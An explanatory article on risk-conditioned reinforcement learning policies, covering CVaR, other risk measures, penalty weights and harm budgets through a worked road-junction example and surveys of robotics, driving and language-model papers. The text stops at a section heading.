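# Risk-conditioned policies: training one controller that can act cautiously or aggressively on request

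## What a risk setting is and how it changes a decision

A risk-conditioned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that takes an extra number, the risk setting, as input alongside its observations of the world. The risk setting determines how heavily bad outcomes count when the controller chooses an action, so the same network behaves cautiously at one setting and more boldly at another without retraining. Researchers have built such policies for wheeled and legged robots, for simulated cars and for language models.

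An adjustable risk setting is useful because the right amount of caution varies from place to place. NAVER LABS's article *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) gives the example of a robot that should move very carefully near small children and as efficiently as possible in parts of a warehouse where only other robots go. The paper behind that article, *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021), adds that a robot cautious enough not to scare pedestrians might be too cautious to get through a narrow passage. An operator would rather change a number than swap controllers. How much control the number gives is a harder question, and a single decision at a road junction shows much of the difficulty.

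### A vehicle waiting to cross

A vehicle waiting to cross traffic at a junction might have three possible actions: wait for a longer gap, creep forward, or go at once. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, to an action. Each step earns a reward, a number that the designers set high for good events and low for bad ones. A quick crossing might earn a few points, and a collision might lose many. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

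What matters for the choice is the return, the total reward from that moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

When the controller chooses an action, the return is uncertain because an oncoming driver may brake, fail to notice, or speed up. Each action therefore has a return distribution, which is the set of returns that could follow it and their probabilities. Conventional reinforcement learning keeps only the mean of that distribution, so it can't distinguish a safe action from a gamble with the same mean, as Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. A distributional critic is a network that estimates the whole distribution.

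Here are return distributions for the junction that are simple enough to work through by hand.

| Action | Return without a collision | Return with a collision | Probability of a collision | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | – | 0% | 5.00 |
| Creep | 7 | −50 | 1% | 6.43 |
| Go | 10 | −50 | 5% | 7.00 |

The probabilities are invented, but the −50 matches the collision reward in the driving simulations from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019).

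A risk-neutral policy ranks actions by mean return alone. Going has a mean return of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, so the policy goes, and it collides in one crossing out of twenty. This seemingly reckless behavior follows directly from the reward, because the designers set the collision penalty at −50, which is small enough that the time saved outweighs the crashes on average.

A risk-averse policy gives up some mean return to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. At this junction it might creep, or wait for a guaranteed return of 5. A risk-seeking policy accepts a lower mean for a chance at an unusually good result. If heavier traffic raised the probability of a collision to 10% when the car goes, the mean return of going would fall to 4, below that of waiting. Only a risk-seeking policy would still go, because going could return 10.

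Seeking risk can make sense when failure does little harm. In *Variable Risk Dynamic Mobile Manipulation*, a 2012 workshop paper, Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto contrast a subsystem of a nuclear power plant, where even rare failures matter, with a laboratory robot in a safety harness. The robot can safely look for rare, unusually good trials, which may reveal the starting conditions that make them possible.

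### Value-at-risk and CVaR

"Averse" and "seeking" only give a direction. A setting with values in between requires a risk measure, which is a rule that turns a return distribution into a single number for ranking actions. The most common one in this field starts from quantiles. The quantile q(u) is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least u. If a hundred typical crossings by the "go" action are sorted from worst to best, the first five have a return of −50 and the other ninety-five have a return of 10, so q(u) is −50 for u up to 0.05 and 10 above that.

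Value-at-risk at level α is the quantile q(α). (Finance, where the term comes from, usually flips the sign and reads it as a loss.) It is a poor guide for a vehicle because it can ignore how bad a collision is. At α = 0.1 the value-at-risk is 5 for waiting, 7 for creeping and 10 for going, so going ranks highest, and it still would if the designers changed the value of a collision from −50 to −5,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, list this failure to account for the severity of damage among the standard complaints against value-at-risk.

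Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the whole of the bad tail instead of reading off its edge:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. A small α includes only the worst cases, while α = 1 includes every case and gives the ordinary mean. CVaR can therefore range from extreme caution to risk-neutrality, but no value of α makes it risk-seeking. If a paper using CVaR describes its highest setting as "aggressive", that setting is at most risk-neutral.

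Papers often print a formula for CVaR that is only safe for smooth distributions. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, first defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below q(α). This can be badly wrong when a single return has a large probability, as at the junction. For going at α = 0.1, the quantile is 10. Every possible return is at or below 10, so the formula gives the overall mean, 7. But the worst ten crossings in a hundred consist of five collisions and five clean crossings, and their average is −20. A vehicle using this formula would therefore go at α = 0.1, even though that setting is meant to make it cautious.

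Acerbi and Tasche give a version that handles lumps correctly. It takes the contribution of every return up to the quantile and then subtracts the surplus probability sitting exactly at the quantile:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ( E[Z; Z ≤ q(α)] + q(α) × (α − P[Z ≤ q(α)]) )

Z is the return, and E[Z; Z ≤ q(α)] adds up each return at or below the quantile times its probability. For going at α = 0.1 this is (7 + 10 × (0.1 − 1)) / 0.1 = −20, as it should be. (They call the quantity the tail mean and keep the name Expected Shortfall for its negative.) The slip does no harm to Liu and colleagues, who train on a different expression for CVaR that is also correct for lumpy returns:

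CVaR(α) = the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) × E[max(η − Z, 0)]

The expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of the threshold η. This form suits gradient-based training because a network can learn η alongside the policy.

### Wait, creep or go

For any α of at least 0.05, the worst fraction α of cases contains all the collisions of either risky action, topped up with clean crossings. The three CVaR values are then:

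- Wait: 5
- Creep: (0.01 × (−50) + (α − 0.01) × 7) / α = 7 − 0.57/α
- Go: (0.05 × (−50) + (α − 0.05) × 10) / α = 10 − 3/α

The constants 3 and 0.57 are the expected losses from collisions. Going has a 5% chance of a collision, which lowers the return by 60, from 10 to −50, so its expected loss is 3. Creeping has a 1% chance of a collision, which lowers the return by 57, so its expected loss is 0.57. Each action's score is its collision-free return minus 1/α times its expected loss, so the loss counts once at α = 1 and ten times at α = 0.1.

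Creeping scores higher than waiting once α exceeds 0.285, the solution of 7 − 0.57/α = 5. Going scores higher than creeping once α exceeds 0.81, the solution of 10 − 3/α = 7 − 0.57/α. Below α = 0.05 the formula for going no longer applies, but the ranking stays the same because going scores a constant −50, creeping falls towards −50, and waiting stays at 5.

| α | Wait | Creep | Go | Chosen action | Collisions per crossing |
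|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.00 | −4.40 | −50.00 | Wait | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.72 | −2.00 | Wait | 0% |
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0.00 | Creep | 1% |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.86 | 4.00 | Creep | 1% |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 6.29 | 6.25 | Creep | 1% |
| 0.90 | 5.00 | 6.37 | 6.67 | Go | 5% |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.43 | 7.00 | Go | 5% |

The setting is continuous, but it has produced only two abrupt changes in behaviour. The scores change smoothly with the setting, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is always continuous in α. But the vehicle takes the highest-scoring action, which changes only where two scores cross. An operator who raised the setting from 0.30 to 0.80 would see no difference and might reasonably conclude that it has little effect. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.82 would then multiply the collision rate by five. A policy that outputs a continuous quantity such as acceleration can change more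 gradually, though some choices, like crossing before or after an oncoming car, have no intermediate option.

α sets the share of returns that enters the average, not the probability of collision. In the table, the vehicle collides in 1% of crossings at α = 0.5 and never collides at α = 0.25. The collision rate results from which action has the highest average, and it depends on the traffic and the reward as much as on α.

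The same α can lead to different behavior when the traffic or the collision penalty changes. In the heavier traffic, where going ends in a collision 10% of the time and the other actions are unchanged, going scores below waiting at every α, so the vehicle never goes. At α = 0.9, its collision rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though the traffic is worse. In the original traffic, raising the collision penalty from 50 to 100 also stops the vehicle from ever going, and it raises the α at which the vehicle switches from waiting to creeping from 0.285 to 0.535. At α = 0.5, the vehicle now waits instead of creeping. Anyone who needs to promise a particular collision rate therefore has to calibrate the setting, which means measuring the rate under stated conditions for each α they intend to use.

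### One network for every setting

In the junction example, changing the risk setting meant recomputing a table. A trained policy instead uses a network that maps observations to actions, and conditioning the policy on α means feeding α into that network along with the observations. The policy then changes from π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, to π(a | s, α), so it can give different actions in the same state when α changes. Training has to create the link between a small α and caution, because nothing in the network's structure does.

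At the start of each training episode, which is one run of the task such as a single crossing, the training program draws a random value of the risk setting α. It gives that value to the policy as an input and scores the policy's actions by CVaR at the same α. An episode with α at 0.1 therefore trains the network to do well in the worst tenth of cases when its input is 0.1, while one with α at 0.9 trains it to do well across the worst nine tenths when its input is 0.9. Choi and colleagues also give α to the distributional critic, because the returns that follow an action depend on how cautiously the policy behaves afterwards.

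The same method works for trade-offs other than risk. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes its use in image compression, where users want to trade picture quality against file size. The usual practice was to train a separate model for each trade-off. The Google team instead trained one model to cover the whole range. For each training example, they drew the weights on quality and size at random, used them to compute the error, and gave them to the network as an input.

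Training draws α at random so that the network keeps training across the whole range of settings. If α were held at 1, the network would not be trained to respond to changes in it, and its behaviour at 0.2 would be arbitrary. If training worked through the settings in order, the network would tend to forget the earlier ones. "Stochastic risk preferences" refers to these random draws, and the policy itself need not be random in any other way.

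Most methods keep the drawn risk value fixed until the episode ends, so that one objective applies to the whole return. Zhang and colleagues object that this gives a policy little training on changes to the setting partway through a run, which operators often want to make.

The obvious alternative to one conditioned policy is to train a separate policy for each setting, so five settings need five training runs and five stored networks. Liu and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters, to measure the extra resources that conditioning needs. Their preferred design added 0.74 million parameters, about 1%, and took 1.08 times as long to train as one fixed-setting model. Peak memory rose from about 13 to 15 GiB.

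That is much less time than five separate runs take, but the figure is per thousand training updates. If a conditioned policy needs more updates to get equally good at every setting, the saving shrinks. A conditioned policy also accepts any value in its range, including 0.37, while specialists exist only at the values someone trained. It may not behave correctly at every value it accepts, however.

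### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of risk-sensitive control is much older than the neural networks now used for it. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) studied the standard model of repeated choice, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. They maximised the certain equivalent of the reward rather than its mean. The certain equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. When risk aversion is mild, it is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The degree of risk aversion was a constant in the problem, so changing it meant solving the problem again.

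*Variational Bayesian Optimization for Runtime Risk-Sensitive Control*, a 2012 conference paper by Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, describes experiments with adjustable risk settings on the uBot-5, a 19-kilogram balancing robot with two wheels and two arms. A 3.3-kilogram weight swung into the robot, which had to move its arms quickly to stay upright. From 45 trials, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the average cost of each arm movement and how much that cost varied. They then chose the movement that minimised the average cost plus κ times the standard deviation of the cost, where a positive κ is risk-averse, zero is risk-neutral and a negative κ is risk-seeking. Changing κ required a new search through the model but no new trials on the robot. For 15 of the 45 trials, they drew κ at random from a normal distribution, an early form of stochastic risk preferences, so that the search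 would cover movements suited to different attitudes to risk.

Much as at the junction, changing the risk setting had almost no effect over one part of the scale and a large effect over another. In ten test trials at each setting, the movements chosen at κ = 2 and κ = 0 were so similar that the researchers found no significant difference in average cost or its variance. At κ = −2, the robot failed to recover about half the time.

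In their workshop paper, Kuindersma and colleagues had the same robot learn to lift a heavy, sloshing bottle of detergent in 30 trials. Without further practice, they then picked a movement that reliably kept the robot from rolling about, as one might want in a cramped space. Both methods searched directly over the numbers describing a movement, three for the balancing task and seven for the lift. The researchers warned that policies with many parameters could take many trials to optimise, and a neural network has at least thousands of parameters.

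*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that the return distribution deserved study in its own right. Earlier work had used it only for particular purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour. Once deep networks could estimate the distribution, a training program could compute CVaR at any α from the same estimate. In 2019, Tang and colleagues became the first to feed α to the policy network itself, in simulated driving. Choi and colleagues used the approach on a real wheeled robot in 2021, and by 2026 Liu and colleagues had applied it to language models.

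## Choosing what the setting measures

At the junction, α was the risk setting and the return for a collision stayed at −50. An operator could instead leave α at 1 and change the −50, or state how many collisions per thousand crossings are acceptable. A risk setting can therefore be the parameter of a risk measure, a penalty weight or a harm budget. Any of these can make the vehicle wait, creep or go, but they differ in what stays fixed when the traffic changes. A harm budget fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the vehicle gives up as much speed as it must to stay within it. A penalty weight fixes the penalty for a collision, and the collision rate depends on that penalty and the traffic. A risk measure fixes only how the vehicle weighs unlucky outcomes against lucky ones, so the collision rate depends on the traffic and on the penalty the designers chose.

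### Ways to weigh a bad outcome

CVaR gives equal weight to every return in the worst fraction α and ignores the rest. Other measures let the weight tail off gradually. Many of them, CVaR included, are distortion risk measures, which reweight the quantiles q(u) of the return:

ρ(Z) = ∫ q(u) g′(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The function g rises from 0 to 1, and g(u) is the share of the total weight that goes to the worst fraction u of returns. If g(u) = u, each return counts according to its probability and ρ is the ordinary mean. If g rises steeply at first, bad returns count for more than that. Three common choices are:

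- CVaR: g(u) = min(u/α, 1).
- Power law: g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ for caution and g(u) = uⁿ for risk-seeking, with n at least 1.
- Wang: g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A positive θ is cautious and a negative θ is risk-seeking.

When n is a whole number, the cautious power law scores each action by the average worst result of n independent tries. With n = 2, for example, the score is the average of the worse of two attempts.

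The entropic risk measure works on the returns themselves instead of their quantiles. It is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson maximised in 1972, and Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write it as

(1/β) × log E[exp(βZ)].

A negative β makes the score cautious because the exponential then gives more weight to low returns. The score equals the mean return at β = 0, and it approaches the worst possible return as β goes to −∞ and the best as β goes to +∞.

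An expectile is a balance point. The mean is the number e at which the average excess above e equals the average shortfall below it. The expectile at level τ weights the two sides differently:

τ × E[max(Z − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − Z, 0)].

At τ = 1/2 the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.1 shortfalls below the expectile count nine times as much as excesses above it. For an action with only two outcomes, the expectile is the mean after the odds of the bad outcome are multiplied by (1 − τ)/τ.

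At the junction, each risky action has two outcomes, so using any of these measures has the same effect as overestimating or underestimating the probability of a collision. The table shows a moderately cautious setting of each measure.

| Measure | Setting | Collision counted as (go, really 5%) | Collision counted as (creep, really 1%) | Score of going | Score of creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
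| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.00 | 5.86 |
| Power law | n = 2 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 4.15 | 5.87 |
| Wang | θ = 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 2.43 | 5.07 |
| Entropic | β = −0.02 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 4.51 | 5.95 |
| Expectile | τ = 0.25 | 13.6% | 2.9% | 1.82 | 5.32 |

Waiting still scores 5, so the vehicle creeps in every row. The choice of measure matters less here than the choice of its parameter. The measure matters more when the operator wants to seek risk, when someone changes the units of the reward, or when scores from several vehicles must be added.

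### Coherence and risk-seeking

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. An action whose return is never lower must score at least as high. Adding a sure amount to every return must add that amount to the score. Multiplying every return by a positive number must multiply the score by the same number. Finally, the score of a sum of returns must be at least the sum of the separate scores, so that pooling risks never makes them look worse. (Finance states this last condition for losses and calls it subadditivity.)

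Value-at-risk fails the last condition. Suppose two vehicles each cross once by going, independently of each other. At α = 0.06, each has a value-at-risk of 10, because the probability of a collision is only 5%. These sum to 20, but at least one vehicle collides in 9.75% of cases, so the value-at-risk of their combined return is −40. Someone who approved each vehicle on its own score would underestimate the risk of the pair. CVaR at the same level gives −40 for each vehicle, −80 in total, and −42.5 for the pair, so adding the separate scores overstates the pair's risk.

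The entropic measure fails the scaling condition. At the junction, the vehicle goes when β is above about −0.007, creeps when β is between about −0.039 and −0.007, and waits when β is lower. Multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change the task, but it would move the thresholds to about −0.0039 and −0.0007, so a vehicle at β = −0.02 would wait instead of creeping. Marthe and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually normalises rewards, which reduces the problem. Even so, a value of β chosen for one reward function can't be carried over to another.

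CVaR is coherent at every setting. The power law and Wang's measure are coherent at their cautious settings, where a worse return gets at least as much weight as a better one. Expectiles are coherent for τ up to 1/2. In that range, weighting gains by τ and shortfalls by 1 − τ gives a concave function, so the pooling condition holds.

These measures all fail the pooling condition at their risk-seeking settings, because a measure that rewards variation gives two gambles a higher total when it scores them separately than when it scores their steadier sum. An operator who wants a risk-seeking setting therefore has to give up coherence. CVaR has no risk-seeking setting, and under it the vehicle never went in the heavier traffic. Under Wang's measure at θ = −0.5 the vehicle goes, because going scores 7.76 and creeping scores 6.87.

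### How many policies one setting contains

The entropic measure partly makes up for its awkward parameter by making planning simpler. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that it is the only non-linear measure that lets a planner work backwards from the end of a task one step at a time, as planners do for the mean. For CVaR, the best action usually depends on both the current state and the reward collected so far.

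They used this to study how the best policy changes over the whole range of β. It changes only at isolated values of β, and they prove that there are finitely many of these. In a typical randomly generated problem, each change alters one action, in one state, at one time step. Their algorithm, DOLFIN, searches for the change points by calculating how far β can jump before the best action could change, and takes small fixed steps only near a change point.

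Their main test was a shop that holds at most ten items and reorders ten times under random demand. They found 20 different optimal policies between strong risk aversion and risk-neutrality, compared with three for the junction. Although the setting accepts any real value, an ideal risk-conditioned policy for this shop would have only those 20 behaviours.

With the whole list, the planner also doesn't have to choose β. It can score all 20 policies on a measure that the shopkeeper understands, such as the chance that the total return falls below a quarter of the best achievable mean. That would happen about once in 9,000 runs with the risk-neutral policy and about once in 79,000 with the best of the 20. A policy that also took earnings so far into account could have reduced it to about once in 1.6 million, so restricting the search to entropic policies excluded a much safer policy by this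 measure. This assumes that the planner knows the probabilities of demand. A robot that has to learn them can't list its optimal policies exactly, though it could still use an easily understood measure to set its parameter.

### Expectiles in a population of players

Risk-seeking is useful in some competitive games, since a losing player may need to gamble. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI 2024) uses expectiles because CVaR ignores the best cases. Its algorithm, Risk-sensitive PPO, changes a few lines of proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method. During training, the network that predicts future reward makes an error δ at each step, which is positive when events turn out better than predicted. The algorithm multiplies positive errors by τ and negative ones by 1 − τ. Jiang, Liu and colleagues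 prove that the resulting values rise steadily with τ, from the worst case as τ approaches 0 to the best case as τ approaches 1. Because the algorithm applies these weights at every step, the result is not the expectile of the total return, and the same τ can produce much more caution in a long game than in a short one.

As a demonstration, they trained nine agents, with τ from 0.1 to 0.9, to reach a flag near water in a wind that pushed them in a random direction half the time. They then trained populations of agents to play competitive games against each other while a training program adjusted each agent's τ. The populations played at least as well as those trained with other methods, and they developed visibly different styles.

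This method trains a population of agents, not one risk-conditioned policy. Each agent has its own network, and τ affects its training but is never an input, so changing the attitude to risk means switching to another agent. Jiang and colleagues wanted varied opponents so that no agent would overfit to one style of play, and a population provides them. However, an operator who wants an adjustable setting gets only a set of specialist policies.

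### Pricing harm with a penalty weight

A penalty weight leaves the attitude to luck at risk-neutral and changes the reward instead:

reward = task reward − weight × harm.

At the junction, a risk-neutral vehicle goes when the collision penalty is below 64.25, creeps when it is between 64.25 and 193, and waits when it is higher. Raising the penalty therefore produces the same behaviours in the same order as lowering α from 1 towards 0, but the two changes work differently, as the score of going shows.

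| | Return for a collision | Weight of collisions in the average | Score of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, penalty 50 | −50 | 5% | 7.0 |
| α = 1, penalty 100 | −100 | 5% | 4.5 |
| α = 0.5, penalty 50 | −50 | 10% | 4.0 |

Doubling the penalty doubles the harm assigned to each collision but still weights it by its true probability, while halving α keeps the penalty at −50 and doubles the weight. The scores are similar because collisions are the only possible bad outcome at this junction.

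Suppose instead that 20% of waits turn into long hold-ups with a return of −5, while the other 80% return 7.5, so the mean is still 5. With a collision penalty of 200, the vehicle still waits, because creeping has a mean return of 4.93. At α = 0.2 with the original penalty, the worst fifth of waits consists entirely of hold-ups and averages −5, while the worst fifth of creeping outcomes averages 4.15. The vehicle now creeps, and collides in 1% of crossings, at a setting that made it wait when waiting was dependable. It goes back to waiting only when α falls below 0.0475. CVaR depends only on the size of the return, so it doesn't distinguish harm from delay. An operator who lowers α to protect pedestrians also makes the vehicle more averse to long delays, and the two aims can conflict.

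*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, is the largest demonstration of penalty weights as inputs. The team built a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which one network controls every road user in worlds with up to 150 of them. For each road user, the network receives the weights of that road user's reward and its dimensions, which range from a pedestrian's footprint to a truck seven metres long. It doesn't receive the weights of the other road users, so it has to handle neighbours without being given their style.

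The team draws the weights separately for each agent at the start of each episode. They put the number of reward inputs at twelve, although their table of training ranges lists ten that vary:

- the penalties for a collision and for leaving the road, each uniform between 0 and 3
- the penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light, uniform between 0 and 1
- the penalties for uncomfortable acceleration and for reversing
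- four weights on lane-keeping, which cover direction, speed along the lane, centring and a preferred side
- how close the agent must come to a waypoint, between 2 and 12 metres

Reaching a waypoint earns a reward of 1, so a collision weight of 3 subtracts as much reward as three waypoints earn. The collision penalty also includes a tenth of the vehicle's speed in metres per second, whatever the weight. At 10 metres per second, the total penalty therefore ranges only from 1 to 4 as the weight goes from 0 to 3, and even the most reckless driver in training loses some reward for crashing at speed.

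Training across many driving styles evidently doesn't prevent a policy from driving well. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The network has about six million parameters, half of them in the part that chooses actions. Without further training, it beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks: 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA (averaged over three sets of routes), 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, and 99.16 against 94.3 on Waymax, where the team had to devise the overall score.

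It is less clear how much the collision weight controls by itself. In a long simulation with the collision, off-road and red-light weights all at their maximum, the agents averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no matching figure for a low collision weight, so the size of the effect is unknown. They did run the policy with 200 random draws of the weights on nuPlan scenarios, and looked for the inputs that best explained the differences in path. The preferred side of the lane explained the most, followed by the waypoint radius, centring, comfort and the two other lane-keeping weights. The collision weight wasn't among the top six. That may only mean that ordinary scenes offer few chances to collide, but it is a reason not to judge from an input's name how visibly it will change the driving.

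A high penalty weight does not guarantee that an agent will stop at red lights, because the weight only sets how the penalty trades off against other rewards. If an agent discounts future reward, a long enough red light could make running it worthwhile even at a high penalty. The agents' obedience came from the training conditions. The team limited red lights in training to ten seconds, so that agents with a high weight never had a reason to learn to run them. The agents then also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

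Penalty weights have a practical advantage in training, because a program can recompute an event's reward with different weights after the event has happened. *Hindsight Reward Tweaking via Conditional Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on policies that take reward parameters as inputs, was an early step in this direction. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) go further in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acts only under the normal reward but stores each component of that reward, such as progress and effort, separately. In training, about half of the updates use the normal weights. The rest multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4, recompute the stored event's reward and give the new weights to the network as an input.

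The tests used three simulated bodies and varied the requested running speed, standing height and penalty on effort. On requests other than the normal one, the average score was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. This was close to the score of an agent that had trained under all the rewards with three times as much experience. Performance on the normal task also improved, by around 10% in a larger set of benchmarks, but a network with a small critic did not improve.

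Control weakened as the request moved further from the normal reward. This is expected, because if the normal policy never tries a manoeuvre, the record contains no examples of it to re-score. The weakening matters for safety because the most cautious settings may well be furthest from normal behaviour. None of the three requests concerned harm, so the result supports the method more than it supports any claim about risk.

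### Allowing a fixed amount of harm

A harm budget takes harm out of the reward and limits it directly. The policy maximises expected reward while keeping expected harm per episode at or below a limit ε. Suppose a crossing that ends in a collision earns 0 and counts as 1 unit of harm, and the operator allows a 2% chance of collision. The best policy creeps in three crossings out of four, at a 1% risk, and goes in the fourth, at a 5% risk, so the average risk is exactly 2%.

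Neither α nor a penalty weight could produce that rate here, because under both the collision rate jumps from 1% to 5%. The budget achieves it by choosing randomly between creeping and going. For any budget between 1% and 5%, the vehicle behaves as if the collision penalty were 64.25, the value at which creeping and going tie. Below 1%, the implied penalty is 193. The operator sets the collision rate, and the training program finds the corresponding penalty. When the traffic worsens, the penalty adjusts and the rate stays the same, provided the policy has learned to recognise the new traffic.

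Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to accept the budget as an input. They gathered experience at only three budgets, 20, 40 and 60 units of cost per episode, and wanted the policy to obey the others too. Their value estimate is a product of two parts, one that depends on the state and action and one that depends on the budget:

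Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε).

The state-and-action part can learn from all the experience, and the budget part only needs to interpolate smoothly between the three trained budgets. For each budget, a separate calculation finds the implied penalty weight λ and favours actions with a higher reward value minus λ times cost value. The policy network learns to imitate the result.

The researchers tested simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" that had to circle or run without leaving a safe area or, in some tasks, exceeding a speed limit. Budgets ranged from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The table gives the average overshoot, in units of cost, on the ten budgets not used in training. The baseline is a standard constrained method that adds the budget to the observations.

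| Task | Constraint-conditioned policy | Budget added to the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 |

Feeding the number into the network was not enough. Blending the actions of the two nearest specialist policies gave erratic results. One version overshot by only 0.03 with the ant, less than Yao and colleagues' method did, but by 60 with the running drone.

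Tracking a budget should also mean making use of it, but these averages measure only overshoot. An episode that stays under budget counts as zero overshoot, however far under it is, so a policy that always acted cautiously, even with a generous budget, would look perfect. The averages also don't show which budgets the policy exceeded, which matters because an overshoot of 3.25 is under 5% of a budget of 70 but about a third of a budget of 10.

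More recent methods track how much of the budget remains during an episode. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, gives the policy the cost it may still incur, and aims to keep within the limit on unfamiliar tasks without retraining. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) update the budget after every step and forbid any action whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Their method learns from recorded data, including ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error is ruled out. They report matching or beating earlier methods while staying safe.

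Brahmanage and Kumar point out that simple subtraction from the budget is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose a vehicle at the junction has a budget of 0.02 expected collisions, and creeping carries a risk of 0.01. If it creeps without colliding, nothing is subtracted, so it may creep again at the next junction with the full 0.02. After ten junctions it has run a risk of nearly 10% without ever exceeding its apparent budget. Subtracting 0.01 each time it creeps, whether or not it collides, would stop it after two. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget in random environments.

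*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget on average and still take dangerous individual actions. Its method converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action just before the vehicle takes it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar check that leaves the trained policy unchanged and shifts probability between its actions according to the remaining budget and an estimate of future cost. Both methods rely on predicted costs, so a budget stated in exact numbers is only as reliable as the model that makes the predictions.

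### Which one to use

A harm budget suits cases where someone outside the engineering team sets the limit, because it is the only one of the three stated as a rate of harm. The harm must be one that the training program can count and that happens often enough in training to estimate its rate. Penalty weights suit tasks with several kinds of harm that an operator wants to adjust separately, as in GIGAFLOW. A risk measure suits tasks where the reward already assigns an acceptable value to every outcome and the only choice left is how much to guard against bad luck. Designers can also combine these settings, for instance by fixing the collision penalty and letting the operator choose α.

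| Risk setting | What stays fixed | What the number promises | What a layperson could specify | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR level α | The rewards and the share of worst cases that counts | Good average results in that share of cases, but no rate of harm | "Plan for the worst tenth of trips" | The rewards are sound and the operator wants caution up to risk-neutrality |
| Power-law n, Wang θ or expectile τ | The rewards and the extra weight on bad or good luck | A degree of caution or boldness, but no rate of harm | For the power law, "judge by the worse of two tries" | Risk-seeking has a use, as in games or safe practice |
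| Entropic β | The rewards, including their units | A trade between the mean and the spread of returns | A threshold that a program translates into β | The probabilities are known and planning must be exact |
| Penalty weight | The price of each harm | An exchange rate between harm and progress | "A collision is as bad as missing three waypoints" | Several harms need separate control |
| Harm budget ε | The expected harm per episode | An average rate of harm in conditions like those in training | "At most one collision per thousand crossings" | Someone has set a limit on a harm that is easy to count |

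## Training one policy across randomly drawn settings

After the designers decide what the number measures, they have to train one network to respond to it. Most methods repeat the same six steps, with different choices at each step.

1. Draw a setting, usually once per episode. The designers choose the range of α and how often each part of it comes up. A uniform draw between 0 and 1 is common, but it gives only one episode in twenty a value below 0.05, so designers who care most about extreme caution might draw small values more often.
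2. Act on it. The policy runs for an episode with that α as an input. Zhang and colleagues instead draw new weights on the quantiles at each decision.
3. Store the data. Every step produces a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Off-policy methods can learn from old behaviour, so they keep these records in a large store called a replay buffer. They can keep each record's α with it, or drop it and draw a new α whenever they reuse the record. On-policy methods learn only from fresh data and soon throw it away.
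4. Update the distributional critic. The program moves the predicted return distribution towards the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The designers choose how to represent the distribution and whether the critic receives α.
5. Compute the risk measure. The program turns the predicted distribution into one score, using the episode's α or the newly drawn one.
6. Update the policy. The program adjusts the policy network so that, given this α, it favours actions with higher scores. Then the loop starts again.

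Tang and colleagues report that training an ordinary risk-neutral policy with a distributional critic, and applying α only when the vehicle is on the road, does not work. One likely reason is that such a critic's predictions are based on the policy behaving risk-neutrally afterwards.

### A bell curve for the return

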